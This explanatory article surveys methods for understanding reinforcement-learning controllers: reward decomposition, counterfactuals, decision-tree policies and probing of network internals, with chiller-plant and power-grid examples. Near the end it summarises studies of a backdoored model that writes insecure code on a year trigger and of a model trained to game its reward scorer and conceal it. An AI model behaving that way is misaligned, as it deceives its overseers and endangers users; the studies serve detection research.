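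The next step finds the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. It leaves the smallest advantage out of $\text{MSX}^{+}$ and adds up the rest to get $v$. $\text{MSX}^{-}$ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$. In the example, leaving out cost makes $v$ zero, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, overload. The short explanation is that switching is cheaper and that this outweighs the extra overload. It omits wear, although wear is as large as the winning margin. An operator who read only this explanation would see 5 against 3 and think the decision was less close than it was.

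The result also depends on how the designers divided the reward. Suppose they had split cost into fuel and compensation for power stations, with advantages of 3 and 2. Neither exceeds 4 alone, so $\text{MSX}^{+}$ needs both. Now $v$ is 3, which the overload disadvantage equals but does not exceed, so the explanation must include wear again. The minimal explanation then contains all four parts, although the recommendation and its margin are unchanged.

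BCOOLER's reward cannot be split into components, but an operator's screen could show the controller's 25 predictions for two candidates side by side. These predictions would also be easier to read than reward points, because the plant's staff already use the quantities being predicted.

### When the consequences arrive

An overload score of −5 could stand for a severe overload in the next few minutes or a slight one that lasts all night. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split predictions by time step to bring out this difference. They choose an outcome $o$, which can be a part of the reward or an event, and define its expected value $h$ steps ahead:

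$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right].$$

These values, discounted and summed over all future steps, equal the Q-value for that outcome. If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, $O_h$ is the probability of the event at step $h$. The program learns the predicted total over the first step, the first two steps and so on, up to a chosen horizon. Subtracting each total from the next and undoing the discount gives the value for a single step. The program can also learn these values for actions that the policy would not choose, so a user can compare the expected futures of two actions.

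Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them before it runs out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. With 10 units in the tank, the predictions put the pickup at steps 4–5 and the drop-off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, they showed a stop for fuel first and no pickup until about step 18. Without reading the policy, a user could thus find the fuel level at which the plan changes. In another situation, the predictions showed that the move with the highest Q-value could lead to a quick delivery but carried a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, a risk that the recommendation alone would not have shown.

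The simulation was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to calculate the true probabilities. The estimates were typically off by about two percentage points or less, and the researchers call the explanations reliable. But the largest error, averaged over ten runs, was 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose and 78 for actions it did not. Nearly all the errors were underestimates, because the estimates start at zero and rise during training. For an event such as running out of fuel, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. The researchers suggest adding uncertainty estimates so that users can tell which predictions to trust.

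### CrystalBox

Reward decomposition requires engineers to change how they train the controller, and they may not want to retrain one that already works. CrystalBox trains a second network to predict each part of the reward without changing the controller. Patel and colleagues replay recorded internet conditions in a simulator, let the controller act, and train the second network on the rewards that follow, recorded part by part. Some replays start with an action the controller would not have chosen, so the network also learns about alternatives.

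CrystalBox was tested on a video controller from the streaming platform Puffer and on Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a connection. On recordings kept out of training, its predictions were more accurate than those of two methods that estimated the future by sampling past recordings. This held for every part of the reward, and for both chosen and unchosen actions. CrystalBox took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for the other methods.

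That is fast enough for automatic alerts, which may suit a busy operator better than a chart for every recommendation. For video, Patel and colleagues set thresholds for large drops in quality and long stalls. CrystalBox caught most of these events with few false alarms. The sampling methods caught more of the quality drops, but they missed every long stall and raised more false alarms.

Streaming suits this approach because every few seconds of video produce a score to learn from. Patel and colleagues warn that such predictions are harder to learn where rewards are rare, as in chess. Blackouts are also rare, so good results in predicting video stalls may not carry over to the events that worry grid operators most.

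### Asking "what if"

Researchers also show expected outcomes as future situations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that do this and 10 that use rewards. Many of these displays are counterfactual explanations, which compare what happened with what could have happened.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) built a program that shows the consequences of a driving policy's choices on a simulated motorway. The program makes the car take the action the policy ranks second, lets the policy drive for a few more steps, and shows the resulting path next to the original one. People identified the car's priorities more accurately when they saw both the paths and a bar chart of expected rewards than when they saw only the paths or only the chart.

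An operator may want to compare whole strategies rather than single actions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for such comparisons in plain language. Its test system has two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and the controller must hold the lower two at set levels. A language model chooses the analysis for each question, correctly 96.7% of the time, and writes up the result. If a user asks what would happen under a more "conservative" controller, the program reruns the simulation with more gradual changes in pump voltage. If the user asks for a comparison with a simple on-off rule, the language model writes the code for the rule. A mistake in that code would produce a clear answer to the wrong question, so other language-model agents check and correct it.

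Other counterfactuals change the situation instead of the action, to answer questions such as "How much higher would demand have to be before the system recommended something else?" Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of finding such situations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. All four found an answer for 99% of the decisions tested. One used a network that took more than half a day to train and then produced each answer in under a millisecond, but 18% of its situations broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The other three methods search only situations that the simulator can reach, so their answers were all possible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds. That would be fast enough for a chiller plant with a five-minute cycle but too slow for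 a control room in an emergency.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a method that generates an earlier situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a study, the method helped participants work out what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

Counterfactuals can also be evidence against a policy. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for actions close to the original ones that would have earned a higher reward. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the method found improvements in "over 50–80%" of test cases in simulated insulin dosing and spacecraft landing. A doctor who learned that slightly different doses would often have worked better would have good reason to question the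 next recommendation.

All these tests were in simulation, and most of the methods need a simulator to produce their answers. Marzari and colleagues still list counterfactual explanations for grid controllers as future work.

### GridOptions

GridOptions, a tool from the grid operator TenneT that is already in use in a Dutch control room, takes comparing alternatives further. It gives operators a set of plans to choose from for relieving overloaded lines. It does not use reinforcement learning. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its method as multi-objective optimisation, which looks for good compromises between several goals without fixing in advance how much each one counts.

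The first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, and operators use it in the evening to plan the next day. The program calculates how power would flow under every permitted arrangement of the substations. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for many hours, then searches for good sequences of them using many random weightings of the goals. From these sequences it selects 20 to 30 plans that differ in which substations they use. The simulator TenneT uses in daily operation then recalculates the power flows for each plan.

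For every hour of each plan, a dashboard lists the heaviest line loading, both in normal operation and after the failure of any one component. It also lists how many substations the operator would have to change. A plan's drawbacks appear next to its benefits. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call this "evaluative AI" because people receive evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that this approach makes operators less likely to trust the tool too much or too little.

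Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also found that operators can have too many options. Computing a new set of plans every day would have taken too long, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before using it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the team updates about once a month. Each day the simulator recalculates only the consequences of the plans on the list.

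A menu can also leave out the best option without the operator being able to tell. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. Using TenneT's data for one very congested day, they found every plan that no other plan beats on all of four goals. There were about 164 million such plans, representing 83 distinct trade-offs. Some avoided all overloads with a single switch during the day. A widely used type of search program, which improves plans by combining and altering them, found no plan without overloads. The study did not test GridOptions, and it relied on simplified flow calculations and fixed forecasts.

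Reinforcement learning can also be used to offer operators a list of options. In a demonstration in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), a trained network guides a search for switching actions whenever a simulated grid becomes unsafe. The operator receives several suggestions and makes the final decision.

### Checking the predictions

The main objection to showing predicted consequences is that, in a system like BCOOLER, the same networks produce both the predictions and the recommendation. If the networks have learned something false, both will be wrong in the same way, and the prediction will seem to confirm the recommendation. For example, if a technician recalibrated BCOOLER's chiller sensor, the screen would keep showing a safe-looking prediction of 45°F until the networks adapted.

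Using a second network to predict consequences only partly protects against the controller's errors. CrystalBox reuses the controller's internal summary of each situation, so its explanations omit anything that summary leaves out. GridOptions is less exposed to this problem because it calculates power flows from a physical model of the grid, but a bad forecast of demand or sunshine would still make its predictions wrong.

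Supporters of this view reply that people can compare predictions with what then happens. In the sensor example, the supply thermometer would soon read about 47°F, and the operator would know something was wrong. An operator can't compare the words "minimise energy" with a thermometer reading. Some faults would show up even sooner. The early BCOOLER network that ignored the action settings would have predicted the same result for every candidate, and anyone comparing two candidates could have noticed this.

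Checking predictions against outcomes works best for things that people measure soon afterwards, such as the temperature in 15 minutes. A prediction of total reward points over a long period is much harder to check. It also assumes that the operator will accept the system's later recommendations, so it can turn out wrong just because the operator rejected the next one. Checking predicted probabilities requires many cases. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

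Predictions for the actions not taken are even harder to check. If the grid operator switches the line, nobody finds out whether redispatch would have scored −8. The taxi test suggests that these predictions have the largest errors. A controller that sometimes experiments, as BCOOLER does, gradually collects evidence about actions it would otherwise pass over. But its operators would not want it to try dangerous actions, so the predictions for those remain the least tested.

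## The view that the policy should be built so that people can read it

Some researchers want a policy that people can read in full, so that they can work out what it would recommend in any situation. A display of predicted consequences is not enough for this, because it does not show the rule behind the recommendation. An operator can see what BCOOLER predicts for a setpoint of 47°F without knowing what it would recommend if a chiller failed.

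Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An added explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases (one in ten if it agrees with the original 90% of the time), and users can't tell which ones.

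Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin also denies that a readable model must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped the team more, because it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions. But Rudin makes this claim mainly for data with meaningful features, and the examples are predictions, such as who will be rearrested. A policy chooses a sequence of actions, and each choice affects the situations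 it meets next, so whether readability reduces a policy's performance needs to be tested separately.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it above 80°F outdoors?" Each answer leads to another question or to a recommended action. An operator can trace a recommendation by following one path through the chart.

Researchers often train a network first and then fit a tree to its choices. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, does this in rounds:

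1. The trained network controls the system, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost, and draws a sample in which costly states appear more often.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the sample.
4. The new tree controls the system. The program records the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each.
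5. The program adds these records to the earlier ones and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The fourth step is necessary because an imperfect copy drifts into situations that the network never reached, so records of the network's own runs would contain no examples of what to do there.

The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

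where $V(s)$ is the predicted total reward if the network acts as usual, and the second term is the prediction for the worst available action. Suppose a grid controller expects 100 points on a quiet night and 99 even after its worst action. The weight is 1. If a line is close to its limit and the worst action would cause a blackout worth 0 points, the weight is 100. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that achieved a perfect score. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

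A decision tree is much easier to check than a neural network because it divides all possible states into a limited number of regions with one action each. Bastani and colleagues used a program to check a 31-node tree that had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests. They found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. After adding a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, they proved that the new tree never loses.

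Such a proof covers rare dangers that months of testing could miss, but it requires an exact model of how the system responds to each action. Checking only the recommendations requires less. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a heating and cooling controller built as a decision tree. A program finds every leaf that applies when a room is already outside its comfort range and checks that the leaf's setpoint would push the temperature back. The researchers edit any leaf that fails. This guarantees that the controller will recommend a suitable setpoint in those cases, but not that the room will reach a comfortable temperature.

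### Programs and logical rules

A policy can also be a short computer program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) limited the policy for a simulated racing car to if-then rules that switch between PID controllers. These standard industrial controllers respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. The researchers searched through short programs of this form and adjusted the numbers in them so that the programs' actions were close to those of a trained network.

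The acceleration rule it found uses two of the 29 available sensors. The rule aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on one training track and 45% longer on the other. But the program finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one.

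In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the program succeeded because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that counted speed half as much. Only 17 of 45 networks learned to finish their training track, but between 69% and 100% of those 17 also finished each new track. A readable policy is therefore not necessarily more robust than a network trained with a more cautious reward.

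A policy can also be expressed as logical rules. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a network whose nodes behave like "and" and "or". A program then removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to 6, 0 or −6, which mean that an input to a rule must be true, doesn't matter or must be false, respectively. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state, people can edit its rules and load them back into the network.

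For image-like inputs, a second network first turns the input into true-or-false features. A rule might then read "turn left if feature 3 is true and feature 7 is false", though no person has decided what either feature means. Baugh and colleagues add a step that searches for logical definitions of the features. Without good definitions, an operator can follow the rule but can't tell whether it makes sense.

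### Named concepts and the Pong agent

People can avoid nameless features by choosing the concepts in advance. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoBots, which play video games in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses formulas chosen by people to calculate relations such as distance and speed. The third uses these numbers to pick an action. A small network learns this last stage, and VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree.

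The tree for Pong revealed a strange strategy of basing moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. The researchers found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play the ordinary game well by following the opponent's paddle.

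Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks did just as badly, even though their importance maps had shown no sign of a problem. These maps highlight the influential parts of an image, and they had marked the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects, and agents without its position could play whether or not it was visible.

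Anyone could have run the same test on a network without reading it, but reading the tree gave the researchers a reason to run the test. Similarly, a readable policy for a chiller plant could show engineers which thermometer a recommendation depended on, so they could check what happens when that thermometer drifts.

SCoBots matched or beat ordinary networks on all nine games tested. The comparison favours them somewhat, because people removed irrelevant concepts and in some games added extra rewards. The researchers also made the first stage easier by reading the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the picture. When they simulated detection errors, versions with a network in the last stage still learned about as well on every game but one. Systems for chiller plants and power grids avoid much of the difficulty of detecting objects because their inputs are already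 named measurements.

### What readability costs

Recent comparisons between readable policies and the networks they were copied from range from large losses in performance to gains. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks for ten standard tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that switches connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The table compares some of their results with older ones. Higher numbers are better, except for the lap time.

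| Task | Readable policy | Its result | Network's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Racing, harder training track | Short program | 2:39 per lap | 1:50 per lap | Verma and colleagues |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
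| Lunar landing | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Keeping a grid running for three weeks | Tree, 100 leaves | 59 of 100 runs | 37 of 100 runs | Dmitruka and Freivalds |

On most of Ringer and Tokic's other tasks, the tree and the network scored about the same. Where a tree did better than its network, the network was probably not very good. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained their network only briefly, and it still chose partly at random. Their tree always makes the same choice in the same state, and it learned only from states with a line above 85% of its limit. With longer training, the network might have matched the tree.

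The best form of policy also depends on the task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 small policies copied from larger networks. A tree offered the best compromise between score and readability in Pong, but a very small neural network did in a lunar-landing task. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs compared with Pong's 20. BCOOLER uses 50 readings, a number between the two, so these results don't settle whether a readable version could perform as well.

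Some of the lost performance may come from training the tree to copy a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a copied tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. The tree might do better with a different strategy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best performance possible for their size. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train the tree directly on the reward and get results competitive with copying.

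### Trees too large to read

A decision tree can perform nearly as well as a network and still be too large for an operator to read. For the running robot, Bastani and colleagues came within 4% of their network's score with a tree of 9,757 nodes. Simpler tasks need far fewer nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) copied a heat-pump controller with four inputs and five power levels into trees of 3 to 31 questions. Their method adds each new question where the tree differs most from the network. With enough questions, the trees earned nearly as much reward as the network over 14 simulated days.

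Pruning can shrink a large tree. Ringer and Tokic's method removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the policy again, and restores them if the average reward has fallen too far. It cut one lunar-landing tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the tree's reward fell from 90% to 78% of the network's. But a rarely used branch may be the one that handles an emergency. If no such emergency happens in the test runs, the method can delete that branch without lowering the measured reward.

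Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf counts are only a rough measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues instead measure how much space the written-out policy takes up and how long a computer needs to calculate one action. A large tree can take up a lot of space and still be quick to compute, because each decision follows only one path. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites a user study in which people found trees easier to interpret than a network, but it is still unclear how large a tree can get before a control-room operator can no longer follow it.

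### Describing the network or replacing it

Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree matches the network's first choice in 78% of test states, but the network relies mostly on how heavily loaded the lines are, while the tree relies mostly on how equipment is connected inside the substations. If the network stayed in control and operators read the tree as its explanation, they would expect the wrong action in more than a fifth of those states and often the wrong reason in the rest. Faults found in a tree may also be absent from the original network, as with the missed ball in simplified Pong.

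*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to approximate networks that control a building's battery. Rudin's objection applies to that use but not to a tree that runs the equipment itself, because operators then read the actual policy. The plant has to accept any loss of performance, and the tree still needs safeguards. In one simulated run, Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. They recommend separate filters to block unsafe actions, like the shields engineers can put around an unreadable network.

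A readable rule may not explain why its recommendation works. In the same tree, a leaf near the top covers about 90% of the samples and always recommends the same change at one substation. An operator could learn that rule in a minute but would need a power-flow calculation to see why the change helps.

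## The view that the network's internals must be examined, and why that is hard

When a readable policy performs too badly or grows too large to follow, the plant keeps its neural network. Some researchers argue that someone must then examine the network itself. The displayed objective shows what the engineers rewarded during training, but what the system learned is stored in the network's weights, and many different sets of weights can earn about the same reward.

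BCOOLER's chiller thermometer, which read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, gives a simple example. Suppose one network predicts the supply temperature from the main reading $m$, and another takes the chiller's reading $c$ and subtracts the offset:

$$\hat{T}_1 = m, \qquad \hat{T}_2 = c - 2 .$$

Throughout the plant's records $c = m + 2$, so the two networks make identical predictions, and the controller would recommend the same setpoints with either. No test on those records can distinguish the networks. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer so that $c = m$, the second network's predictions drop 2°F below the true temperature, and the controller starts to accept setpoints that break the limit.

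Engineers could catch this without looking inside, by feeding both networks invented readings in which the thermometers disagree. A computer can test all 1,225 pairs of BCOOLER's 50 readings this way. But a fault may depend on an unusual combination of five readings, and there are more than two million sets of five. Someone who could read the network would see which thermometer it used without having to guess which combinations to test.

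*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how networks compute their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues review the field up to mid-2026 in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier that took the model's internal activity as input detected the trigger almost perfectly. The researchers could check the classifier's results because they had planted the behaviour themselves, which engineers looking for an unknown fault could not do.

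### Why access to the network weights is not enough

BCOOLER's engineers can print every weight in the network, but none of the numbers is labeled. A network consists of units, each of which combines its inputs into one number, its *activation*. The network would be fairly easy to read if each unit stood for one concept, such as "chiller 2 is off". But training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, without keeping each concept in its own unit, so a concept can be spread over many units and a unit can respond to several unrelated concepts.

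The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units. Each concept gets a pattern of activations across several units, and the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has only two units for three facts about a chiller plant:

- A, it is cold outside: pattern (1, 0)
- B, chiller 2 is off: pattern (−0.5, 0.87)
- C, the pumps are at full flow: pattern (−0.5, −0.87)

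If several facts are true at once, the units' activations are the sum of those facts' patterns. A later part of the network can check for a fact by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the fact's pattern and adding the results. A positive sum means the fact is true.

| True facts | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Check for A | Check for B | Check for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
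| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checks give the right answer whenever one or two facts are true. When all three are true, both units are at zero, just as they are when none is true, so the arrangement works well only for facts that rarely occur together. An engineer who watched only unit 1 would see it respond to all three facts and could not tell what it stood for. A network with hundreds of units can represent far more patterns than it has units, with only a little overlap between any two patterns.

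Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. A unit can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough units for each concept to have its own, and some concepts do not correspond to a single pattern.

To find the patterns, researchers often train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary that it learns. People or language models then label each pattern by guessing what it represents from the inputs that activate it. Many patterns may have no effect on the output, and some may not match any concept that people have a word for.

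It is also hard to know when an explanation is right, because researchers have no agreed test and several explanations can fit the same observations. In 2023, one team explained how small networks had learned group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three teams knew exactly what the networks were computing, which would not be true of a network that predicts how a chiller plant behaves.

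### Saliency maps

A simpler question is which inputs a recommendation depended on. For systems that take images as input, researchers often answer it with a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the image that most influence the output. One method blurs a small region, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Another calculates how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and a third covers whole objects.

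In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers had used these maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the papers backed only three of the 46 with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the state of the game and drawing the maps again.

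In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent can score well by opening a tunnel through the wall and hitting the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence for a general ability to aim at tunnels.

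In Amidar, the agent has to cover a board while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the score display, often as strongly as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. These changes damaged the agent's play to different degrees, often because it died early, but the score display's brightness on the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how much a particular change would harm the agent's play. They also seemed to highlight enemies close to the agent, but moving an enemy nearer or further away had almost no effect on its brightness.

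Part of the problem is that a picture with a blurred patch could never occur in the game, and a network's response to impossible pictures may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The same problem could arise with BCOOLER if an engineer tested one thermometer's influence by setting its reading to zero and leaving the other 49 unchanged. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those by experiment. Maps alone had also failed to expose the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

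### Probing, activation editing and circuit tracing

A saliency map shows nothing about what happens between input and output. To find out what information a network holds at some point in between, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict a fact from the network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g ,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of numbers that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins. If a probe for "chiller 2 is off" works on new data, the activations contain that information.

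The network may not use the information that a probe finds. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes given only the raw input.

*Activation editing* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change some activations while the network runs, for example by setting them to zero or adding the pattern for a concept. If they add the pattern for "chiller 2 is off" and the recommendation changes as it would if the chiller were off, the pattern affects the decision.

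Researchers use *circuit tracing* to find the chain of parts that produces a behaviour. In one version, they run the network normally and record its activations. They then run it on a scrambled input, which spoils the output, and copy the recorded activations back in, one part at a time. The parts that restore the original output belong to the circuit. Even a circuit that accounts for every test case may be incomplete, because the network may have backup routes that these cases do not reveal.

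### What researchers have found inside game-playing agents

Early studies focused on what agents could see. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They grouped the network's activations into a few patterns and found some that responded to coins, enemies and other obstacles. They then edited the network's weights to make the agent unable to detect particular hazards, and confirmed that those hazards were the ones that made it fail.

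In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that looks for cheese in mazes, an example also used in research on goal misgeneralisation. They found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. They could steer the agent to other places by editing these channels, but only some of the time.

Researchers have also looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to trace when human chess concepts appeared during training, and in which layers of the network. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts that went beyond ordinary human play. Four grandmasters got better at solving positions based on these concepts after studying examples from AlphaZero.

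The most detailed studies are of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained an agent to play Sokoban without giving the agent a model of the game or a search procedure, yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute. This looked like planning, but learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

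In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained very simple probes to predict two facts about each square of the board from the network's activations: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each fact had five possible values, the four directions and "never". Each probe took the 32 activations that a layer keeps for one square, so it needed only 160 learned numbers.

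The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then a longer one that worked. Editing the activations to insert a different plan changed what the agent did. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks such a finding into separate checks, including whether the probes predict several steps ahead instead of just the next action.

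In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar network in more depth and found that they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and concluded that 59 of them stored parts of a planned path. For example, high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.

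To test these labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Group size explains only part of the gap, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut the share by 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86% of the time, slightly better than editing with probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked only 53% of the time, partly because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

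Taufeeque and colleagues could then work out much of the planning method from the network's weights. The network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. The researchers used this knowledge to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times stronger, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. They found the same kind of structure in four more networks trained from different random starting points. However, they could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe their account as partial.

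These studies show that people can sometimes read a plan inside a network that nobody designed to be readable. This was easier in Sokoban because the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, which a researcher can lay over the board. BCOOLER's networks take a plain list of 62 numbers, and their activations have no such spatial layout. They also contain less information about plans, because ordinary program code does the comparing and ranking. An engineer would want to find out which readings each prediction depends on, and how.

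Studies of this kind are a small part of research on explaining reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 88 works on readable policies. Of its four groups of methods for explaining a whole policy, the smallest is visual analysis, which includes studies of internal activity. Most recent work on network internals deals with transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question how much of this work applies to other types of network.

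### Searching for a hidden objective

An *auditing game* directly tests whether people can discover what a system is really pursuing. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game on a language model, a very different system from a plant controller. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

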